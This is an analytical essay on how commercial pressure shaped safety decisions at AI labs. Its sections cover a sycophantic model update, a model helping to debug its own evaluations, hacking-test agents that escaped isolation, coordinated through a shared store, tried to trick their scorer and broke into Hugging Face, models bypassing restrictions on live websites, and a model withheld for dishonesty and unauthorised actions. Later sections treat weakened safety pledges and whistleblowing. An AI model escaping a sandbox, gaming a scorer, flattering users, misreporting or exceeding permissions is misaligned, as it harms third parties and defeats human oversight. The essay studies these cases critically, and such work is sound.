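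*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains why OpenAI released a model update that flattered users. The company had begun to train the model partly on whether users gave its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Before release, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery to weigh against the good results, so it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

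The figures were misleading because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and then took their approval as a sign that the model was ready. People tend to like flattery, so this flaw in the model probably improved the results.

The managers approved the release partly because nobody had measured the problem. But OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, and the managers could have listened to the testers. Self-interest may have had its greatest effect on what the company measured. A business that depends on people coming back has an obvious reason to track whether they like the product, and less reason to develop a test that might show they like it too much. The managers could have weighed the evidence in good faith and still chosen wrongly, because nearly all their data supported a launch.

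OpenAI said it would block future launches over problems of this kind, even if it could not measure them precisely and even if users liked the model.

### Claude's help with its own tests

Anthropic made a smaller compromise before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the model's system card, staff working under time pressure used Claude to debug the software that evaluated it, analyze the results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such access to influence how its own abilities were measured, but it did not consider the risk significant for this model.

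Although nobody has shown that Claude tampered with anything, the case is useful because Anthropic itself described the production pressure, without a leak or a lawsuit. Its staff knew about the risk, saved time by accepting it, and could have checked the software by hand if their managers had allowed a later release.

Anthropic therefore seems to have made this tradeoff knowingly rather than out of ignorance, though it thought the risk was small and was willing to disclose it. That estimate is hard to check. If Anthropic trusted Claude because Claude had done well on other tests, its confidence was only as reliable as the software that ran those tests. The shortcut would also become more tempting as models get better at programming, which is when a badly behaved model could do more with it.

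### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The most serious known case began with a safety evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an AI agent (a model that works through a long job using software tools) has to exploit a security flaw in a target program. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have, to find out what its models could do without them. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

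The agents instead exploited software flaws and used exposed login credentials to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Their goal was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They treated it as a risk that the scorer would check whether they had found their answers by the intended method, but it apparently did not.

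OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the agents' behavior over a few weeks, so the record of what its staff did comes mainly from the company. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message between agents to May 12, two months before the break-in. An agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking other agents to upload it, in a software store that many of them shared. Other agents found the notes and began leaving their own.

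By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access, but training and testing continued.

On June 27, a security tool detected an agent searching the internal network for ways into other machines. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and also discovered that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before.

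The agents then used the store so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. When staff investigated the next day, they discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff shut the store down, canceled the agents' credentials, closed the security holes they had found and built a replacement. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, two days after the shutdown.

Agents were back on the internet within about a day. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code.

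Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, another alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own computers. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They compared findings with Hugging Face on July 20 and realized that OpenAI's agents were probably the intruders. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

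### Why the tests continued

OpenAI's employees together knew enough to be worried, but they had not combined what they knew. A team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, and the staff on call had learned about the messages in June. OpenAI writes that when it repaired the store in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the message board existed or how important it was. OpenAI therefore restarted the tests without these leaders knowing what other employees had noticed six weeks earlier.

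This is a much better example of structural secrecy than the resignations that Barkett and colleagues cite. It resembles the Challenger launch decision, where Thiokol's first advice never reached the officials who approved the launch. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI deliberately withheld the warning.

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the records of the main model's training and found that the model had increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in the computers it was running on. In some cases, the training process had rewarded it for exploiting these weaknesses. Nobody had known this because staff had not yet searched the records for this behavior. The experiments on moral wiggle room showed that people sometimes avoid information that would oblige them to act, but a company that produces millions of long records may also fail to read them because it lacks time or suitable tools.

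The staff on call on June 27 had an innocent explanation for the alarm. Agents taking a hacking test will set off security alarms, so tracing this one to ExploitGym may have reassured them. OpenAI also describes the later attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, so nobody on call had seen anything similar.

By July 5 that excuse was weaker, because OpenAI now knew that agents had seized control of a system they were supposed to use only for downloading software. It repaired the flaws it had found and carried on, much as NASA had fixed each new kind of O-ring damage and kept flying. Each repair may have been sensible, but it addressed only the route the agents had taken, and they still had the same reasons to look for another. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the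 message board were among those 198.

Self-interest is harder to identify here than in the GPT-4o launch. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no product launch depended directly on it. The staff on call had little to gain from letting the test run, except to avoid interrupting their colleagues' work. The company as a whole benefited from fast research and was preparing for its stock market listing.

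That interest may have had more influence on an earlier decision, which was where to install monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of bad behavior, but it had mostly used this on the models that helped its staff write code. It also had a system for customers that reviewed risky actions before a model took them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. (The company made this estimate after learning what to look for, so it may be optimistic.)

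The need for realistic tests doesn't fully explain the gap in monitoring. To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had to remove safeguards that would have stopped them. But a monitor that only watches and calls a human doesn't interfere with the measurement in the same way, and OpenAI now uses such monitors during tests. It may have neglected them earlier because they would have cost money and slowed research, or because it thought the isolated environment was enough. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that the monitoring was inadequate, which is consistent with either reason.

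Convenience may also have affected when staff acted. They continued the test after the June alert, which hadn't interrupted their work, and first shut the store down in July, after a crash had already interrupted it. But the evidence in July was also more alarming, and that may alone explain the different response.

Poor process explains the events of June 27 at least as well as self-interest does. OpenAI is now writing down which behavior staff must report and who may pause a test, which suggests that neither was clear before. In June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

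The July 7 restart is more open to suspicion. OpenAI may have believed its repairs were sufficient, or it may not have wanted to lose another week of research. The company has admitted that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the warnings. It could help settle the question by publishing the messages in which staff decided the tests could resume.

### California's complaint and OpenAI's reply

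California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details.

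OpenAI rejects this account. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also objected that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found.

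Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. This supports OpenAI's suggestion that the problem is technically difficult. But competition could also explain these incidents if it pushes every company to test quickly and monitor too little. The comparison also doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the warnings in May and June.

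California's case also does not settle the question of motive. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The state's lawyers can reasonably allege both before they have seen OpenAI's internal messages. But an employee who ignored a sign may have knowingly accepted the danger, which calls for a different remedy than failing to notice the sign.

The same is true of the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", which Johnson (2026) quotes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. California could prove that a careful company would have expected the attack without showing that anyone at OpenAI did.

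A bad outcome doesn't show what a company values, so the allegation about culture needs other evidence. The state's case would be stronger if a manager had refused an employee's request for better monitoring because of a deadline, and weaker if managers had routinely delayed research when the security team asked them to. California says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. If the case goes to trial, the court may obtain better evidence about motive than is now public.

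### Anthropic's account of its own models

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

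In one case in July, a small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *Fortune* and the *Business Times* reported that the police system had marked the tip as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The harm was far smaller than at Hugging Face, but Anthropic took longer to report the false tip than OpenAI took to discover the break-in. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution, but it too had given its models access to real systems without monitoring them closely enough to notice misuse promptly. A culture peculiar to OpenAI is therefore less likely to explain the July attack. Both companies may have misjudged how models would behave when they met an obstacle, and both were competing to release better models while preparing to go public.

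Anthropic gained from testing its models on realistic tasks, and removing live internet access made the tests less realistic. Its managers could have removed access earlier but did so only after the Hugging Face attack had shown what could go wrong, so their decision is not directly comparable with OpenAI's restart in July.

The report's timing is some evidence against a simple account of self-interest. Anthropic published it about six weeks before its shares began trading, when bad news could have lowered their price. But hiding a known problem from investors just before a listing risks lawsuits, so even a purely selfish company might have disclosed it.

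### The release that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was also less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

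Going ahead would have benefited much the same people as in the earlier cases. OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. This time, OpenAI acted on its researchers' concerns.

The evidence in September 2026 was probably harder to dismiss than the evidence in April 2025, when a few testers felt that something was off but the company's figures looked good. This time, the new model had done worse than the previous one on the company's own alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people want it to. A manager who wanted to release it would have had to explain why.

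The Hugging Face attack had also made a release riskier for OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions resembled the behavior behind the July attack, so if OpenAI had released the model and it had attacked someone, the company could hardly have claimed surprise. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorization.

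Stopping was also easier for OpenAI because it still had GPT-6 Astra on the market and planned to build later models on the same foundation as the abandoned one. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated roughly level with Anthropic's best model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The company's managers couldn't have been sure in September that a later model would do this well, but they knew they were giving up only one model. A smaller company with only one product would have found the same decision much harder.

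Stopping the launch may therefore have been in OpenAI's own interest. Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which would make the decision an expensive publicity stunt, but still expects that accusation, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was concerned about the model and also feared another scandal. If so, the decision shows that a company under commercial pressure can stop a launch, but not that it would do so when the danger was less embarrassing or the model harder to replace.

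OpenAI was also stricter with the new model than with the one it was already selling. On the day of the announcement, Jackson writes, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Comparing each model with its predecessor makes a decline easy to see, but it can also lead a company to treat the predecessor's faults as normal. Withdrawing a product that customers already depend on also costs more than canceling one they have never used.

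### Which decisions become public

Four of these six cases come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, but this doesn't show that OpenAI makes more bad decisions or that Google and Meta make none. OpenAI's employees have talked to reporters, its users have sued it, and it has published detailed accounts of its own failures. If two companies each made ten reckless decisions, and the public heard about six from one and one from the other, the first would look six times as reckless, although it might only have been more open.

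The public rarely learns that a company postponed a launch because of a worrying test, or that it released a model despite one and nothing went wrong. After a three-week delay, outsiders usually see only the launch itself, and often they didn't know the original date. When a release causes no problems, nobody has much reason to investigate. Zeff calls the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case, and it probably was, but unannounced delays could be much more common.

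The sources are biased in different directions, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out. Lawyers and unhappy employees expose bad decisions, while companies have more reason to publicize decisions that make them look responsible. Even when companies admit a failure, they usually describe how they have fixed it.

The 80 or more incidents that California mentions could provide a fairer sample, because OpenAI identified them whether or not they caused serious harm. The list would still leave out any incident the company never noticed. If investigators could see the full records, they could compare the tests that staff stopped with those they let run. If staff stopped tests less often as a launch approached, even when the warnings were equally serious, that would be good evidence that production pressure had affected their judgment.

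## Safety promises and what became of them

AI companies keep most of their release decisions private, but they publish their safety promises, so anyone can compare old versions with new ones. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each loosened a promise, kept one late or apparently broke one.

| Promise | What changed | Date | Reason given | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for long-term safety research | The team reportedly never got close to 20%, and OpenAI disbanded it | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research groups would take on the work | Teams that wanted the same chips |
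| Google: reports on its most powerful models | The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came three weeks after release | March to April 2025 | The release was "experimental" | Google, which launched sooner |
| OpenAI: set safeguards for high-risk models | OpenAI may loosen them if a rival releases a risky model | April 2025 | A rival's release can change the overall risk | OpenAI, if a careless rival goes first |
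| Anthropic: protection against theft of its models, including by staff | An exception for staff who can get access to the relevant systems | May 2025 | None given beside the exception | Anthropic, which was about to launch a model |
| Anthropic: a pause if safeguards are not ready | The promise now depends on what rivals do | February 2026 | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Anthropic, which can keep developing |

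### Computing power and a late report

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after its two leaders resigned.

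The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity tripled every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be about 2% of its capacity two years later. According to *Fortune*, nobody told the team whether its share would be spread evenly over the four years or come mostly in the last. OpenAI could therefore argue that it has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

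Chips that run safety experiments can't serve customers at the same time, so OpenAI gained commercially each time it refused a request for chips. But managers may also have doubted that the experiments were worth the computing power. Without seeing the requests and replies, outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

At the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of its most powerful models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google published a six-page report on April 16 and a fuller one later that month. The company explained that the first release had been experimental, but that label did not change the risks to people already using the model. The three-week delay was short, and slow paperwork could explain it just as well as self-interest.

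### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework on April 15, 2025, to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised that before any adjustment it would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective.

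These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that its leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". But a board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Other companies have similar clauses. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that only the later one lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. When several companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

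### Anthropic's two revisions

Someone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the company's own employees among the possible thieves that its ASL-3 security standard must stop. But a footnote excludes the employees who could steal the weights most easily. These are "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

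Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the policy's ASL-3 security standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had lowered its requirements at the last minute so it could meet them.

The second revision was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training a model that needed the ASL-3 security standard if the company had not yet met that standard. It would withdraw an existing model from customers or delete its weights if nothing else could control the risk.

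The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

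Version 2.2 required Anthropic, at a minimum, to protect any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress against theft by hostile states. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends roughly that level of security to the industry for models with a similar ability. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on how to reach unprecedented levels of security.

Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. To use this exception, Anthropic would have had to conclude that a rival met these conditions. In 2026 it gave up the promise in advance, while acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

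### The case for revising the promises

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that pauses alone may achieve little. In its view, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

This argument is serious, but every company can make it equally well. Suppose five companies each add half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls only from 2.5% to 2%, so each can truthfully describe its contribution as small. If all five therefore continue, the risk stays at 2.5%. Anthropic recognizes this as a collective action problem and says outside bodies should ideally govern all the leading developers.

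The early rules also had defects. In version 2.2, Anthropic required a higher set of safeguards for the most dangerous models but had not yet worked out what most of those safeguards would be, so it could not know whether it would be able to meet the standard. Anthropic now says that it can't specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it relies instead on detailed arguments for safety. Those arguments can adapt to new evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to show that an argument is inadequate than that a company missed a fixed requirement.

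Anthropic had also reserved the right to change its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) defended the revision in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". While it lasted, that impression was valuable to Anthropic because it could reassure recruits, customers and lawmakers.

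### The November 2026 statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

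The signatories are unusually varied. They include safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A few have founded AI companies, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, but most of the prominent signatories are academics and campaigners with no obvious financial interest in Anthropic's failure.

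The word "quietly" fits the first revision better than the second. In May 2025 Anthropic made its exception for insiders in a footnote. In February 2026 it explained its reasons publicly and at length, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper. The signatories have a stronger case that the company weakened its pledges than that it hid the changes.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had earlier described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Anthropic's argument leaves out this effect. If a company that abandons its pause also makes its rivals hurry, continuing development adds more risk than the company's own small share.

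Nate Soares, who signed the statement and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a different objection. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that if a company builds a dangerous technology on the excuse that others would build it less safely, it must do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force it to do so. He doesn't claim to know whether building the technology for that reason is moral. By his standard, Anthropic's efforts to obtain rules for everyone matter more than the wording of its own policy.

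### Anthropic's defense

Dario Amodei had answered similar charges a month earlier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin listed nine recent actions that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's stated aims, including the end of its unilateral commitments. Amodei accepted that the company had handled some of them badly but defended ending the commitments as necessary flexibility.

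Amodei's broader defense is a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and pressures rivals to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

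Amodei's best evidence is that Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos models just after dropping its promise to pause. It first had the models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

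The delay addresses only part of the criticism, because it applied to releasing a finished model, and the old promise had also covered training new ones. Amodei still considers a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons.

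### Telling self-serving changes from honest corrections

If a company always discovers that its rules were too strict, and never that they were too lax, self-interest is a better explanation than honest correction. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, five changes chosen at random would all be loosenings only once in 32 times, but the five cases in the table weren't chosen at random. They are well known because they favored the companies. A fair test would count every change in every version of the rules.

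AI developers have strengthened some safety promises and weakened others. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking the risk that its models could manipulate people through persuasion. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. In its newer policy, Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its staff can now report breaches to an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy.

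However, counting these changes equally would be misleading, because some burden a company far more than others. An extra report takes some staff time, while a pause in training could make a company lose its place among the leaders. Anthropic tightened its rules on disclosure and loosened those that could have forced it to stop. A self-interested company would be expected to do this, but so would one that sincerely believed pausing alone was useless.

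A rule change also deserves suspicion when it comes just before the rule would have delayed a launch. Anthropic's exception for insiders is the clearest example. Such a change can be innocent, since people often discover that a rule is badly written when they first try to apply it. Protecting model weights from every employee with access to them is extremely hard, and a public exception is more honest than a false claim of compliance. But Anthropic could also have kept the rule, admitted that it did not yet meet it, and delayed the launch.

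It is less clear what explains the timing of the 2026 revision. Anthropic changed its policy in the same month it first had Mythos, shortly after finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold. The old rules may therefore have been close to requiring safeguards the company did not have. To settle this, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic's staff expected the old rules to require that spring and when they began drafting the new ones.

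OpenAI added its clause about rivals one day before it released its o3 model. It judged that o3 fell below the framework's "High" threshold, so it did not need the clause for that launch. The clause suggests how OpenAI wanted to be able to act, but is weaker evidence of how it has acted. OpenAI later decided that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold, which required stronger safeguards, so the framework can still constrain the company.

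It also matters whether anyone without a stake approved the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have the least to gain from a launch, but they can't veto these changes. It would help to know whether they supported the two revisions, and whether the board would have gone ahead if they had objected.

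It has become harder to check who makes safety decisions at Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues found that the company once named three internal councils responsible for these decisions but now refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Because the councils were internal, naming them did not show that their members had no stake in the outcome.

On these tests, the exception for insiders looks most like a self-serving revision. It loosened a rule days before a launch, and there is no public sign that anyone without a stake had to agree. The decision to drop the pause commitments is harder to judge, because Anthropic gave a substantial public argument and then delayed Mythos anyway. The tests are of little use for the other three cases, because OpenAI and Google did not rewrite the compute pledge or the promise to publish reports, and the clause about rivals can't be judged fully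 until OpenAI uses it.

Anthropic applies a weaker form of the same idea to its published safety goals, saying it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. The company could make this more convincing by asking the trust to judge whether inability was the reason for any such change.

### How much the current promises bind

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so competitors had already made many of the commitments that a given company lacked. Anthropic's score seems to be based on its 2025 policy, since the researchers quote that version.

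Much of the weakness comes from vague wording. Many companies say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and every company scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. A company with rules like these can change its behavior without changing the text. When xAI revised its framework in 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, and now says only that it may do so.

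The scores measure what companies have written, and a company with a vague policy may still be careful. Smaller developers may also find it easy to make strict promises about dangerous models they are unlikely to build.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight and concrete safeguards. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Its reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also signed the November statement, so the grades and the statement are not fully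 independent of each other.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. Laws that punish a company for breaking its own framework could make its promises more reliable, but they also give it a reason to promise less. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended that document, too, as necessary flexibility.

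## What people inside the companies say

Comparing two versions of a company's safety rules shows how the rules changed, but only staff can say whether their colleagues take them seriously when a launch is due. Staff have careers, friendships and equity to protect, which can discourage them from speaking openly. OpenAI once made departing employees choose between keeping their equity and being free to criticize the company.

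### The price of speaking after leaving

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and that OpenAI has since removed the policy. Many companies offer severance pay in return for such a promise, but OpenAI's departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned.

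Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision threatening to do so. But the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee with $2 million in equity who saw a 5% chance of losing it over a critical interview would face an expected loss of $100,000. Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied with its safety work. If Altman's account is right, a company can discourage safety warnings without its chief executive intending it.

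In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As The Spokesman-Review reported, they wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and to create a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization.

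Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected to lose his equity. He said he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". The letter is good evidence that some insiders distrusted their employers' incentives and had no safe way to report a concern. It is weaker evidence about particular decisions, because the signatories didn't describe any danger that a company had hidden.

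### What surveys and interviews find

Engineers who recognize a problem often can't do much about it. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports software engineers' ethical concerns, drawn from 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even relatively powerful ones often could not resolve their concerns. Better judgment would not have helped these engineers much, because they were not underestimating the risks or accepting them for their own profit.

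*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more recent survey by Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. If the 40% refers only to people who had kept quiet, about a third of all respondents had stayed silent at least partly to protect their equity.

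The 82% is probably a poor guide to how often staff hide serious dangers. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the figure would include someone who once failed to object to an exaggerated product demonstration. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of the leading developers, and applying the figure to them would require knowing how the agency found its respondents. The similar numbers for blacklisting and equity are more interesting because they suggest that removing equity would leave another strong reason to stay silent.

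*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), draws on interviews with current and former insiders at the leading developers. Many did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

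Subtle consequences could discourage employees from raising concerns even at a company that never punishes anyone for it. An employee who gets a duller project after raising a concern can't tell whether the two are connected, and the manager who assigned the project may not know either.

Employees often try internal channels. The same appeal cites data showing that three quarters of the people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first tried to raise the matter at work. But the data cover only people who eventually went to a regulator, so they leave out anyone who raised a concern internally and then gave up, or whose employer fixed the problem.

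Companies can also make this research harder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees about internal whistleblowing channels. The company may have wanted to suppress criticism or may simply have objected to outsiders contacting its staff.

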